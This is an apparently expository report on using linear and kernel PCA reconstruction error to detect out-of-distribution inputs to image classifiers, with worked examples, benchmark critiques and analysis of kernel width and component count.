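# Kernel PCA and nonlinear reconstruction error for detecting novel inputs

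## Background: novelty as distance from a fitted subspace

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives an input from a different source than its training data. Such an input is called out-of-distribution, or novel, while an input from the training source is called in-distribution, or familiar. One family of detectors uses the numbers that a neural network computes internally for each input. These detectors fit a low-dimensional subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) to the numbers from familiar inputs and flag an input as novel if its own numbers lie far from that subspace.

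Principal component analysis (PCA) is the classical tool for fitting such a subspace. Kernel PCA extends it to curved data by applying a nonlinear mapping first. Ndiour and colleagues (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, used distance from linear and nonlinear subspaces as a confidence score for image classifiers. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built detectors for large image classifiers on kernel PCA, and Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) extended the work in a longer paper with the same main title. Kernel PCA repeats the steps of linear PCA in a different space, so this report describes linear PCA first.

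### Why a classifier needs a separate detector

An image classifier ends by computing one number, a logit, for each class it was trained on. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities. None of that total is reserved for "something else", so a network trained only on cats and dogs has to split it between those two classes even when the picture shows an airplane, and nothing in its training makes the split even. Logits of 1 for cat and 7 for dog give a probability of 99.75% for dog, whatever is in the picture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the airplane example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and explain that the classifier may label the airplane with high confidence if it happens to share the features that separate cats from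 dogs.

There is also a theorem for a common type of network, whose units replace negative values with zero (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*). Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because there are finitely many regions, almost any input, if multiplied by a larger and larger factor, eventually enters one region and stays there. The logits then grow linearly at different rates for different classes, so the gap between the largest and the rest grows without limit and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. The theorem needs only the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in a region. Hein and colleagues note that the result does not directly apply to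 images, because pixel values have an upper bound. It explains a mechanism for high confidence on images but doesn't prove that a network will be confident on any particular one.

A detector therefore computes a separate score S(x) for an input x and accepts the input as familiar if S(x) is at least a threshold s. Otherwise, it rejects the input. Depending on the application, the system may then ask a human to step in, move to a safe state, or decline to make a prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). Because engineers cannot know in advance which novel inputs will turn up, they usually set the threshold using familiar data alone, so that most familiar inputs pass. Detecting novel inputs then depends on how well the score separates them from familiar ones.

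### Feature vectors and PCA

The detectors discussed here mostly use the output of a network's penultimate layer, the last one before the final classification layer. For each input, this output is a list of m numbers, the feature vector z. In the MobileNet network that Fang and colleagues used in 2024, m is 1,280. The final layer only takes weighted sums of these numbers to form the logits, using weights learned to tell known classes apart. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that small learned weights discard information that would help distinguish known classes from unknown ones. If so, that is a reason to examine the features before the final layer weights them.

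PCA finds the directions in which feature vectors vary most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as creating new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. For N training inputs with feature vectors z₁, …, z_N, PCA proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the mean μ of the N vectors and subtract it from each.
2. Form the covariance matrix, an m-by-m table. Each entry is the average product of two centred features, so it records how those two features vary together. (Some papers use the sum in place of the average, which rescales the eigenvalues below and leaves the directions alone.)
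3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. They are perpendicular directions of length one, and the eigenvalue λ that belongs to each equals the variance of the data along it.
4. Keep the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix U.

A common guide for choosing q is the explained variance, which is the sum of the q largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all m. For instance, one might take the smallest q that reaches 90%. If q equals m, the subspace is the entire feature space and every input lies in it.

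To score a new input with feature vector z, the detector subtracts the training mean μ and projects the difference onto the subspace, which gives U Uᵀ(z − μ), the closest point that the q kept directions can reach. The linear residual, also called the reconstruction error, is the length of what remains:

e(z) = ‖(I − U Uᵀ)(z − μ)‖

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The detection score is S = −e, so a higher score still means a more familiar input. The projected part and the remainder are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths sum to the squared distance of z from the mean. For a fixed number of dimensions, maximising the variance inside the subspace is therefore equivalent to minimising the squared residuals. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) start from the minimisation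 view and train a subspace directly to make the residuals of familiar data small.

Suppose a training set with two features contains the vectors (8, 7), (2, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 5). Their mean is (5, 4), and the centred vectors are (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each feature has variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The eigenvalues are 9, along the rising diagonal (1, 1)/√2, and 1, along the falling diagonal (1, −1)/√2. The first component explains 9/10 of the variance, and keeping only that component gives a subspace that is the rising diagonal line through (5, 4). The training vectors have residuals 0, 0, 1.41 and 1.41, whose mean square is 1, equal to the discarded eigenvalue. All four residuals are below a rejection threshold of 1.5, so all four vectors are accepted.

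Three new inputs then come out like this:

| Feature vector | After subtracting the mean | Projection onto the line | Residual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.71 | familiar |
| (8, 1) | (3, −3) | (0, 0) | 4.24 | novel |
| (25, 24) | (20, 20) | (20, 20) | 0 | familiar |

The residual measures distance from the subspace but not distance within it. The vector (8, 1) is no farther from the mean than the training vector (8, 7), but it has a large residual because it differs from the mean in a direction in which the training data hardly vary. The vector (25, 24) is far from all the training data, but its residual is zero because it lies on the line.

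### What the score takes for granted

The residual detects novel inputs only if familiar feature vectors lie near a flat subspace and novel ones lie away from it.

PCA assumes that familiar data lie near a flat subspace, and curved data can violate this assumption. Suppose that familiar vectors form a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with nothing inside. The variance is the same in every direction, so with q = 1 PCA returns an arbitrary diameter. A familiar vector at right angles to that diameter has a residual of 1, while the empty centre of the circle has a residual of 0, so the centre is wrongly ranked as more familiar. Raising q to 2 does not help, because any flat subspace that contains the circle also contains its interior. The subspace is then the whole plane, and every point in it has a residual of 0.

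Other distances in feature space can have a similar problem. In their 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues point to an example in which familiar data form a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, and straight-line distance between vectors fails to separate novel from familiar inputs. Whether the features of real networks curve in a way that matters is an empirical question. In 2024, Fang and colleagues suggested that such curvature may be why the linear residual does poorly on these features. They proposed kernel PCA, which maps the features nonlinearly into a new space and then fits a flat subspace there.

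Fitting a curved surface instead of a flat subspace does not help when novel inputs have nearly the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then gave it pictures of dogs. The training did not reward features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' feature vectors largely overlapped with the cats'. From cases like this, they argue that feature-based detection answers the wrong question, because it tests whether an input's features are unusual rather than whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

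Li and colleagues also tried to set an upper limit on the performance of any feature-based detector by training a classifier on both familiar and novel features, information that no real detector has. Even this "oracle" could not cleanly separate the two on difficult test sets. But the oracle was a linear classifier, so its errors do not strictly bound what a nonlinear score could achieve on the same features. The objection also doesn't rule out a residual being useful in the many cases where novel features do differ from familiar ones. They acknowledge that such methods sometimes reach reasonable results on benchmarks.

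### Two measures of a detector

The literature compares detectors mainly by two numbers. In both, "positive" means familiar, which is easy to get backwards.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold and equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen novel one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

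In a small example, 17 of 20 familiar inputs have residuals below 0.8, and the other three have residuals of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.2. Five novel inputs have residuals of 0.9, 1.2, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.0. A threshold that accepts residuals up to 1.4 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, or 95%. It also accepts the novel inputs at 0.9 and 1.2, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. AUROC is the fraction of the 100 pairs of one familiar and one novel input in which the familiar input has the smaller residual. This is true of all 85 pairs that include one of the 17 low-residual familiar inputs, and of 4, 3 and 2 pairs for the remaining three, so AUROC is 94 out of 100, or 94%.

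So a detector can rank almost every pair correctly and still let through two novel inputs in five. FPR95 depends heavily on the few familiar inputs with the largest residuals, since they set the threshold, so it can improve much more than AUROC does. If the familiar input at 1.4 had scored 0.8 instead, the threshold would drop to 1.0 and FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 94% to 96%.

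### The standard test sets

Most experiments on kernel residuals start from a network trained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, so many that exact kernel PCA takes a great deal of computation. Researchers use held-out images from the same collection as the familiar test inputs and images from other collections as the novel ones. For CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues (2024) took novel images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, from three collections made up largely of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365), and from Textures.

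For ImageNet-1K the usual four test sets go back to Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, who picked categories by hand that they judged absent from ImageNet-1K:

| Test set | Content | Images |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene categories, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 |
| Textures | surface patterns, the whole collection | 5,640 |

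Papers commonly report FPR95 and AUROC for each set, along with the unweighted average over all four. That average gives scenes half the weight, since SUN and Places are both scene datasets.

Hand-picking did not remove all familiar content from the test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as novel only if no object from any ImageNet-1K class appears in it, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets and found familiar content in 59.5% of Places, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist. Some of it comes from overlapping categories (Places has "hayfield", ImageNet-1K has "hay"), and some is incidental, like the zebras among the "striped" textures. If the familiar objects in Places were as easy to recognise as those in ImageNet-1K, a flawless detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would accept about 57% of Places, and the benchmark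 would count all of these as errors. The survey did not cover SUN, but its scenes are similar to those in Places, so it may well have similar problems. Results on iNaturalist are therefore the most reliable of the four, and small differences on Places are very weak evidence.

Cleaner sets include NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built from 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 images in ImageNet-1K's own validation set that have an ImageNet label but show something outside all 1,000 classes. These images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot tell the two apart by differences in collection.

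## The residual in a kernel's feature space

Linear PCA fails on a circle of familiar feature vectors because any flat subspace that contains the circle also contains its centre. Mapping each vector (a, b) to (a², b², √2·ab) solves this problem. On a circle of radius 1, a² + b² = 1, so the first two coordinates add up to 1 and the mapped circle lies in a plane in three dimensions. The centre maps to (0, 0, 0), which is 0.71 away from that plane. PCA with two components in the new space therefore gives a residual of 0 everywhere on the circle and 0.71 at its centre.

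Kernel PCA works in the same way, but with mappings that can have too many coordinates to write down.

### Kernels and feature maps

A feature map φ sends each vector to a point in another space, usually one with more dimensions. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) for some feature map φ. The kernel for the map above is (x·y)². For x = (a, b) and y = (c, d), the kernel and the inner product of the mapped vectors both equal a²c² + b²d² + 2abcd, but you can evaluate the kernel without computing the three new coordinates.

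*Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) considers the kernel (x·y)^d, whose feature map lists all products of d coordinates. The number of products grows quickly with d, reaching about 10¹⁰ for images of 16 by 16 pixels when d = 5. Computing the kernel instead takes one inner product of two 256-dimensional vectors and a fifth power.

A function of two vectors is a kernel only if it is symmetric and, for any finite set of points, the matrix of its values has no negative eigenvalues. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), meets both conditions, and its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. The number γ (gamma) sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Since k(x, x) = 1, every mapped point has length one. Two points that are far apart have a kernel value close to 0, so their images are nearly perpendicular.

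Kernel values also give distances between mapped points:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y)

A method that needs only inner products and distances, such as PCA, can therefore run in the kernel's feature space without computing coordinates there. This space is different from the space of the network's own feature vectors, which are now the inputs to φ.

### Kernel PCA from the kernel matrix

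Let z₁, …, z_N be the training feature vectors, and let φ̃(z) stand for φ(z) minus the mean of all N mapped training vectors. Ordinary PCA in the kernel's feature space looks for directions v and variances λ that satisfy

λv = (1/N) Σᵢ ⟨φ̃(zᵢ), v⟩ φ̃(zᵢ)

The right-hand side is the covariance matrix applied to v. It is also a weighted sum of the centred training images, so every direction with non-zero variance is itself such a sum, v = Σᵢ αᵢ φ̃(zᵢ). The unknown is now a list of N weights, even if the space has infinitely many dimensions. Substituting the sum for v and taking the inner product of both sides with each training image leaves an equation that contains only inner products. Its relevant solutions are the eigenvectors of an N-by-N matrix. Schölkopf and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

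1. Compute the kernel matrix K, with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(zᵢ, zⱼ).
2. Centre it: K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + g, where rᵢ is the mean of row i and g is the mean of the whole matrix. The result holds the inner products of the centred images, although nobody has computed their mean.
3. Find the eigenvectors of K̃ with the q largest eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_q, each scaled to length one. The variance along a component is its μ divided by N.
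4. Divide each eigenvector by √μ to get the weights α. Without this step the direction v would have squared length μ; with it, v has length one.
5. Project a new vector z onto component l: f_l(z) = Σᵢ α_{l,i} k̃(zᵢ, z). The centred kernel value here is k̃(zᵢ, z) = k(zᵢ, z) − rᵢ − r(z) + g, and r(z) is the mean of k(zⱼ, z) over the training vectors.

The new vector has to be centred with the training means, r and g, not with means from the test data. Otherwise an input's score would depend on which other inputs were tested with it.

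With the kernel k(x, y) = x·y, the procedure reduces to linear PCA, which has at most m components with non-zero variance on m features. With other kernels, centred kernel PCA on N training points can have up to N − 1. The calculation is still an eigenvalue problem, so it avoids the local minima that can trap neural network training, but it needs an N-by-N matrix, which becomes impractical for very large training sets.

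Schölkopf and colleagues designed kernel PCA to extract features for classification. They computed components from 3,000 handwritten digits in a US Postal Service collection and trained a linear classifier on them. The lowest test error was 4.0%, with 2,048 components of a degree-5 kernel. Linear PCA's lowest was 8.6%, with 128 components. The degree-5 kernel had an error of 5.8% with the same number, so the gain came partly from the nonlinearity and partly from the larger supply of components. The experiment did not test novel inputs, but it showed that the leading nonlinear components carry information about real images that the linear ones miss.

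### The squared residual

The kernel residual is the distance between φ(z) and its projection onto the subspace of the q kept components. The projected part and the remainder are perpendicular, as in linear PCA, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared residual by subtraction:

e_k(z)² = k̃(z, z) − Σ_l f_l(z)², summed over l = 1, …, q

with k̃(z, z) = k(z, z) − 2r(z) + g

The term k̃(z, z) is the squared distance of φ(z) from the mean of the mapped training points. Subtracting each squared projection removes the part of that squared distance that lies along one kept component. Everything in the formula is a kernel value or an average of kernel values. For the kernel x·y, the formula gives the square of the linear residual.

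The subspace is flat in the kernel's feature space, but the inputs whose images lie near it can form a curved region, so the fit can follow a circle in input space. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes this as reconstruction from a nonlinear subspace or manifold in input space.

The subtraction also picks up something that is easy to overlook. The N training images span at most N − 1 dimensions around their mean, and the image of a new vector may point partly out of that span. The squared residual is therefore the sum of two quantities:

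- the squared projections onto the components that the detector discarded, from q + 1 upwards
- the squared distance from φ(z) to the span of all the training images (more exactly, to the smallest flat surface through all of them)

In linear PCA with many more training vectors than features, the training data usually span the whole space, and the second quantity is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is positive for every vector outside the training set because the images of distinct points are always linearly independent, so even a detector that keeps every available component gives new vectors non-zero residuals. Summing the squared projections onto the discarded components would miss the second quantity. Fang and colleagues published a kernel formula in 2024 that does this.

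### Four points on a circle

In a small example that can be worked by hand, the training vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the kernel is Gaussian with γ = 0.5, and the detector keeps two components.

Neighbouring training vectors are at squared distance 2 and opposite ones at squared distance 4, so each row of K contains one 1, two entries of 0.368 and one of 0.135. Every row and the whole matrix have mean 0.468. Centring therefore subtracts 0.468 from every entry, which leaves 0.532 on the diagonal, −0.100 for neighbours and −0.332 for opposite points.

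The eigenvalues of the centred matrix are 0.865, 0.865, 0.400 and 0. The first two belong to the eigenvectors (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, which contrast right with left and top with bottom. They explain 81% of the variance. After the division by √μ, the projection onto the first component is

f₁(z) = [k(z, (1, 0)) − k(z, (−1, 0))] / 1.315

and f₂ has the same form with the top and bottom points. At (1, 0), for instance, f₁ = (1 − 0.135)/1.315 = 0.658 and f₂ = 0. The squared residual is 0.532 − 0.658² ≈ 0.10.

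| Vector | Squared distance from the mean | Sum of squared projections | Squared residual | Part outside the training span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a training point | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71), unseen, on the circle | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| very far away | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Linear PCA with two components gives zero error in all four cases, since its subspace is the whole plane. The kernel residual puts the four in a sensible order. Distance from the mean alone would rank the centre (0.25) as more familiar than the training points (0.53). The residual reverses that order only because the projections account for most of the distance on the circle and none of it at the centre.

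The entire residual for each of the three new vectors lies outside the training span. Keeping the third component as well would reduce the training points' residuals to 0 and leave the other three rows unchanged.

In this example, a threshold just above the largest training residual, 0.10, would reject the unseen vector on the circle, so training residuals are a poor guide to the residuals of new familiar inputs. Four points also approximate a circle only crudely. The vector (0.5, 0), halfway to the centre, has a squared residual of 0.15, lower than the 0.17 at (0.71, 0.71) on the circle. With training vectors spread densely round the whole circle, and the same kernel and number of components, the squared residuals become 0.12 on the circle, 0.14 halfway in and 0.25 at the centre. These are in the right order, but the first two differ only slightly.

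### Why the score needs no pre-image

Linear PCA reconstructs an image as another image, which one can look at. Kernel PCA projects an input to a point in the kernel's feature space, and that point often has no pre-image, meaning that no input maps exactly to it.

Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*, explain why a reconstruction may not be the image of any input when the kernel is Gaussian. We can picture the image of x as a Gaussian bump centred on x. The feature space contains all weighted sums of such bumps, but only the single bumps are images of inputs. In the four-point example, both projections of the centre are zero, so its reconstruction is the mean of the training images. This mean is the average of four bumps centred at different points, so it does not equal any single bump.

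To see a reconstruction, people therefore have to search for an input whose image is as close as possible to the projection. Mika and colleagues do this with an iteration that repeatedly computes a weighted average of the training data, and they restart it from another point if it becomes numerically unstable. On handwritten digits with added Gaussian noise, the mean squared distance to the clean originals was 1.6 times as large for linear PCA as for their method, using the best number of components for each.

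The novelty score uses the distance between φ(z) and its projection. The formula above gives this distance exactly, even if the projection has no pre-image, so there is no need to search for one. Measuring the distance in the original space between z and an approximate pre-image would give a different score that includes error from the search.

### Hoffmann's novelty detector

*Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (Hoffmann, 2007) introduced the squared kernel residual as a measure of novelty. In the demonstration code on Hoffmann's companion page, the user chooses the kernel width, the number of components and how many training points to leave outside the boundary. The number of points left outside fixes the threshold.

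The main alternative was the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which finds the hyperplane that best separates the mapped training data from the origin. A related method, support vector data description, finds the smallest sphere around the mapped data. Boley notes in the lecture slides *Fisher Discriminant Analysis with Kernels* that the two methods give the same result for a Gaussian kernel. Both produce a round boundary in the kernel's feature space. The residual's boundary is elongated along the principal components, so it can fit more closely around data that vary much more in some directions than in others.

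Hoffmann tested this on five two-dimensional distributions: a square, a square with noise, a spiral, a sine curve with noise, and a combination of a ring, a line and a square. The methods used for comparison included linear PCA and the Parzen density estimate, which scores a point by its average kernel similarity to the training data. Hoffmann used 40 components for both the ring, line and square and the spiral, with a Gaussian width σ of 0.4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. (A larger σ means a smaller γ.) *Few-Shot Image Classification Along Sparse Graphs* (2021), which uses the score to compare classes, reports that the score's contours describe the nonlinear shape of the data well.

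Hoffmann also tested two real datasets, handwritten digits and breast-cancer cytology. The digit experiment used zeros as the familiar class and reduced the images to 8 by 8 pixels. Hoffmann describes the results on both datasets only as "competitive". Boley reproduces the plots of AUROC against kernel width, with scales running from 95.5% to 100% for the digits and from 99.58% to 99.72% for the cancer data. Differences within the cancer range are too small to show much about which method is better. The digit range is wider, but an 8-by-8 image has only 64 numbers, against 1,280 for a MobileNet feature vector. Hoffmann's experiments are therefore good evidence that the residual follows curved data in low dimensions, but much weaker evidence that it beats simpler scores on real inputs.

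### From a residual to a statistical test

A residual of 0.17 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the usual residuals of familiar inputs. *Anomaly detection with score functions based on the reconstruction error* (Chapel and Friguet, 2014) turns the score into a statistical test that controls the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. *Un test statistique pour la détection d'anomalies basé sur l'erreur de reconstruction* (Friguet and Chapel, 2016) summarises the method and its results.

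Their version keeps all the components and leaves out the centring, so the residual measures only the distance to the span of the training images. Every training vector then has a residual of exactly 0, which makes the training residuals useless for comparison. Friguet and Chapel instead remove one training vector at a time, fit the span to the others and compute the residual of the removed one:

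τ₋ᵢ = k(zᵢ, zᵢ) − kᵢᵀ K₋ᵢ⁻¹ kᵢ

Here K₋ᵢ is the kernel matrix without zᵢ, and kᵢ contains the kernel values between zᵢ and the remaining vectors. Computing all N values of τ₋ᵢ takes only one matrix inversion, because τ₋ᵢ equals 1 divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹. The p-value of a new input is the share of training vectors whose leave-one-out residual is at least as large as the new input's residual. If the p-value is at most a chosen level α, such as 5%, the input counts as an anomaly.

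In the four-point example, each leave-one-out value is 0.75. The centre has a value of 0.21 by this uncentred measure, so its p-value is 1 and the test accepts it. Accepting the centre is reasonable with so little data, because each training point, once removed, is farther from the span of the other three than the centre is from the span of all four. A very distant vector has a value of 1 and a p-value of 0.

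For the real experiments, Friguet and Chapel chose one class of each dataset as familiar, drew up to 500 training examples from it and averaged over 100 repetitions. They compared their test with k-LPE, a test that uses nearest neighbours. The type I error is the share of familiar inputs that a test flags, and the type II error is the share of anomalies that it misses. These are the results at α = 5% for the largest training set of each dataset:

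| Dataset | Training examples | Type I, kernel residual | Type I, k-LPE | Type II, kernel residual | Type II, k-LPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 500 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| Diabetes | 100 | 5.0% | 4.7% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Thyroid | 100 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Mushroom | 500 | 4.9% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sonar | 100 | 4.5% | 5.6% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| USPS digits | 500 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 8.3% |

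The kernel test's false alarm rate is close to its target. Its type I error is between 4.5% and 5.0% in every row, and was still between 5.2% and 6.1% with only 50 training examples. Because the test accepts about 95% of familiar inputs, its type II error is close to an FPR95. By that measure, the detector is good on the digits but nearly useless on the diabetes and sonar data, where it misses more than 85% of anomalies.

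The comparison with k-LPE depends on dimension. The two tests perform about equally on the first three datasets, which have fewer than ten features each. The other three have at least 60 features each. The kernel residual does better on the digits and slightly better on sonar, while k-LPE fails to control its false alarm rate on the mushroom data. The one-class SVM has the lowest AUROC on all six datasets. With 500 training digits, for example, its AUROC is 96.0%, compared with 97.8% for k-LPE and 98.7% for the kernel residual.

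Chapel and Friguet also prove that the test is uniformly most powerful when anomalies are spread evenly over the region that familiar data occupy, which means that no other test with the same false-alarm rate would catch more of them. The natural test in that setting flags inputs where familiar data are sparse, so the result depends on the residual being larger where the density is lower. They support this link with an approximation that relates the kernel matrix to the density. There is also no particular reason to expect the novel images that reach a classifier to be spread evenly over the familiar region.

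### Contaminated training data

All of this assumes the training set contains only familiar inputs. PCA minimises squared residuals, so a single outlier can strongly influence the subspace, and using a kernel does not remove this problem.

Adding a fifth training vector, very far from the circle, to the four-point example changes the eigenvalues of the centred matrix to 1.17, 0.86, 0.86, 0.40 and 0. The first component now points from the circle towards the stray vector. With two components, the squared residual of the stray vector falls from 1.47 to 0. Only one component remains for the circle, and if it is the left-right one, the squared residuals of (0, 1) and (0, −1) rise from 0.10 to 0.53. A distant vector elsewhere still has a squared residual of 1.32. The detector therefore accepts inputs like the stray vector and reconstructs half of its genuine training data badly.

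One remedy is to fit the model, discard the training points with the largest residuals and fit it again. Nguyen and De la Torre, in *Robust Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, attribute an iterative method of this kind to Lu and colleagues. It should work as long as the outliers have large residuals. In the five-point example, it would discard genuine points at the first step, because the stray vector has the smallest residual.

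Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010), in *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, propose a more robust alternative. They measure robustness by the breakdown point, the share of corrupted data at which an estimate can become arbitrarily bad. In their high-dimensional setting, where there are about as many variables as observations, they put the breakdown point of all earlier algorithms at zero and that of their own at 50%, the maximum. They also say their algorithm is easy to combine with kernels. The danger with a Gaussian kernel is somewhat different from the one the breakdown point describes. Every mapped vector has length one, so no outlier can be arbitrarily large, but an outlier can still dominate a component, as the fifth vector shows.

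## How kernel width and the number of components change what counts as novel

The four-point example used γ = 0.5 and two components. With the same four training vectors and still two components, other values of γ give these squared residuals:

| γ | (1, 0), a training point | (0.71, 0.71), unseen, on the circle | (0, 0), the centre | Very far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1.98 |
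| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

At γ = 5, the unseen vector on the circle looks almost as novel as one very far away. At γ = 0.01, the centre's residual exceeds the circle's by only one ten-thousandth.

The kernel gets narrower as γ increases. At the extremes of γ and of q, the number of components, the Gaussian residual ranks inputs in the same order as simpler standalone detectors already in use.

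### No components: a density estimate

If q = 0, there are no projections to subtract, and the squared residual is just the squared distance from the mean of the mapped training vectors:

e_k(z)² = 1 + g − 2r(z)

The number g is the same for every input, and the average similarity r(z) is the Parzen density estimate up to a constant factor. The two scores therefore rank inputs identically for any γ.

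On the four-point circle, this score wrongly favoured the centre over the training points at γ = 0.5. A narrower kernel reverses the order once γ exceeds about 1.22. At γ = 2, the average similarity is 0.26 at a training point, 0.16 at the unseen vector on the circle and 0.14 at the centre, so the unseen vector scores only slightly better than the centre even though it should count as familiar. Keeping two components corrected the order at γ = 0.5. Components therefore let a wide kernel follow a shape that the density estimate can follow only with a narrow kernel, which needs more training data to fill the gaps between points.

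### Very wide kernels: the linear residual

When γ‖x − y‖² is small, the exponential is close to its first-order expansion:

k(x, y) ≈ 1 − γ‖x‖² − γ‖y‖² + 2γ x·y

Centring removes the constant and every term that depends on only one of the two vectors. This leaves 2γ (x − μ)·(y − μ), the inner product of linear PCA multiplied by 2γ. The components are therefore the same as in linear PCA, and the squared kernel residual is about 2γ times the squared linear residual, a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking. Fang and colleagues credit this limit to Hoffmann.

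How small γ has to be depends on the new input as well as the training data. In the earlier linear example, the distant vector (25, 24) had a residual of 0. With one component and γ = 0.001, the training vectors off the line have squared residuals of 0.004 and the vector (8, 1) has 0.036, both as the approximation predicts. But (25, 24) has 0.75, so the detector rejects it easily. It is too far from the training data for the first-order expansion to be accurate. It passes a threshold equivalent to the earlier 1.5 only when γ is reduced to about two millionths. For any fixed γ, an input that is far enough away has a squared residual close to 1 + g, even if it lies on the linear subspace.

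The approximation also fails if q reaches the number of directions in which the training data vary. The linear residual is then 0 for every input in the space those directions span, so the first-order term vanishes and the second-order terms, proportional to γ², decide the ranking. These terms contain squares and products of the original features, much like the mapping to (a², b², √2·ab) that solved the circle problem earlier. For training vectors spread densely round the unit circle, a small γ and q = 2, the squared residual at distance ρ from the centre is approximately

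γ² [2(1 − ρ²)² + ρ⁴]

This equals γ² on the circle and 2γ² at the centre. Keeping four components removes the ρ⁴ term, so the score measures only how far ρ² is from 1. A very wide kernel with enough components can therefore be excellent at detecting points off the circle. But at γ = 0.0001 the differences it relies on are around 10⁻⁸, and 32-bit arithmetic can't resolve differences that small when subtracting numbers close to 1.

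### Very narrow kernels: nearest-neighbour distance

As γ grows, every kernel value between distinct training vectors tends to 0, and their images become perpendicular vectors of length one. Suppose the detector keeps all available components. The residual is then the distance from φ(z) to the span of the training images, and for a large training set

e_k(z)² ≈ 1 − Σᵢ exp(−2γdᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance from z to the i-th training vector. (Centring adds terms of order 1/N, which do not change the limiting ranking.) The nearest neighbour soon dominates the sum. If the two nearest training vectors are at distances 1 and 1.1, the first contributes about 4,400 times as much as the second at γ = 20. The ranking therefore approaches that of distance to the nearest training vector.

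That is a respectable detector, but the residual is a poor way to compute it. In the same example, the nearest neighbour's term is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so subtracting it from 1 in double precision gives exactly 1. Searching for the nearest neighbour directly avoids this rounding problem.

Dropping some of the components makes detection worse. The non-zero eigenvalues of the centred kernel matrix are now all close to 1, so no component is much more important than the others, and their order depends on tiny differences, such as which training vectors have a near-duplicate. Suppose a new vector has a kernel value of 0.9 with one training vector and almost 0 with the rest. If the kept subspace contains that training vector's image, the squared residual is about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If that image is perpendicular to the subspace, it is about 1. Two inputs equally close to the training data can therefore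 get very different scores because of the arbitrary order of the components. Fang and colleagues say that PCA becomes "meaningless" for large γ, which is right for a truncated subspace but too strong if the detector keeps every component.

### The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) also includes the Parzen estimate as a special case. It accepts an input z if a weighted sum of kernel values, Σᵢ αᵢ k(zᵢ, z), is at least ρ, which here is a threshold found in training, not a radius. The weights αᵢ are non-negative, add up to 1, and cannot exceed 1/(νN), where the user chooses ν between 0 and 1. Schölkopf, Platt and Smola (2000) point out in *Kernel Method for Percentile Feature Extraction* that ν = 1 makes every weight 1/N. The score is then the Parzen estimate, which the residual also gives with q = 0.

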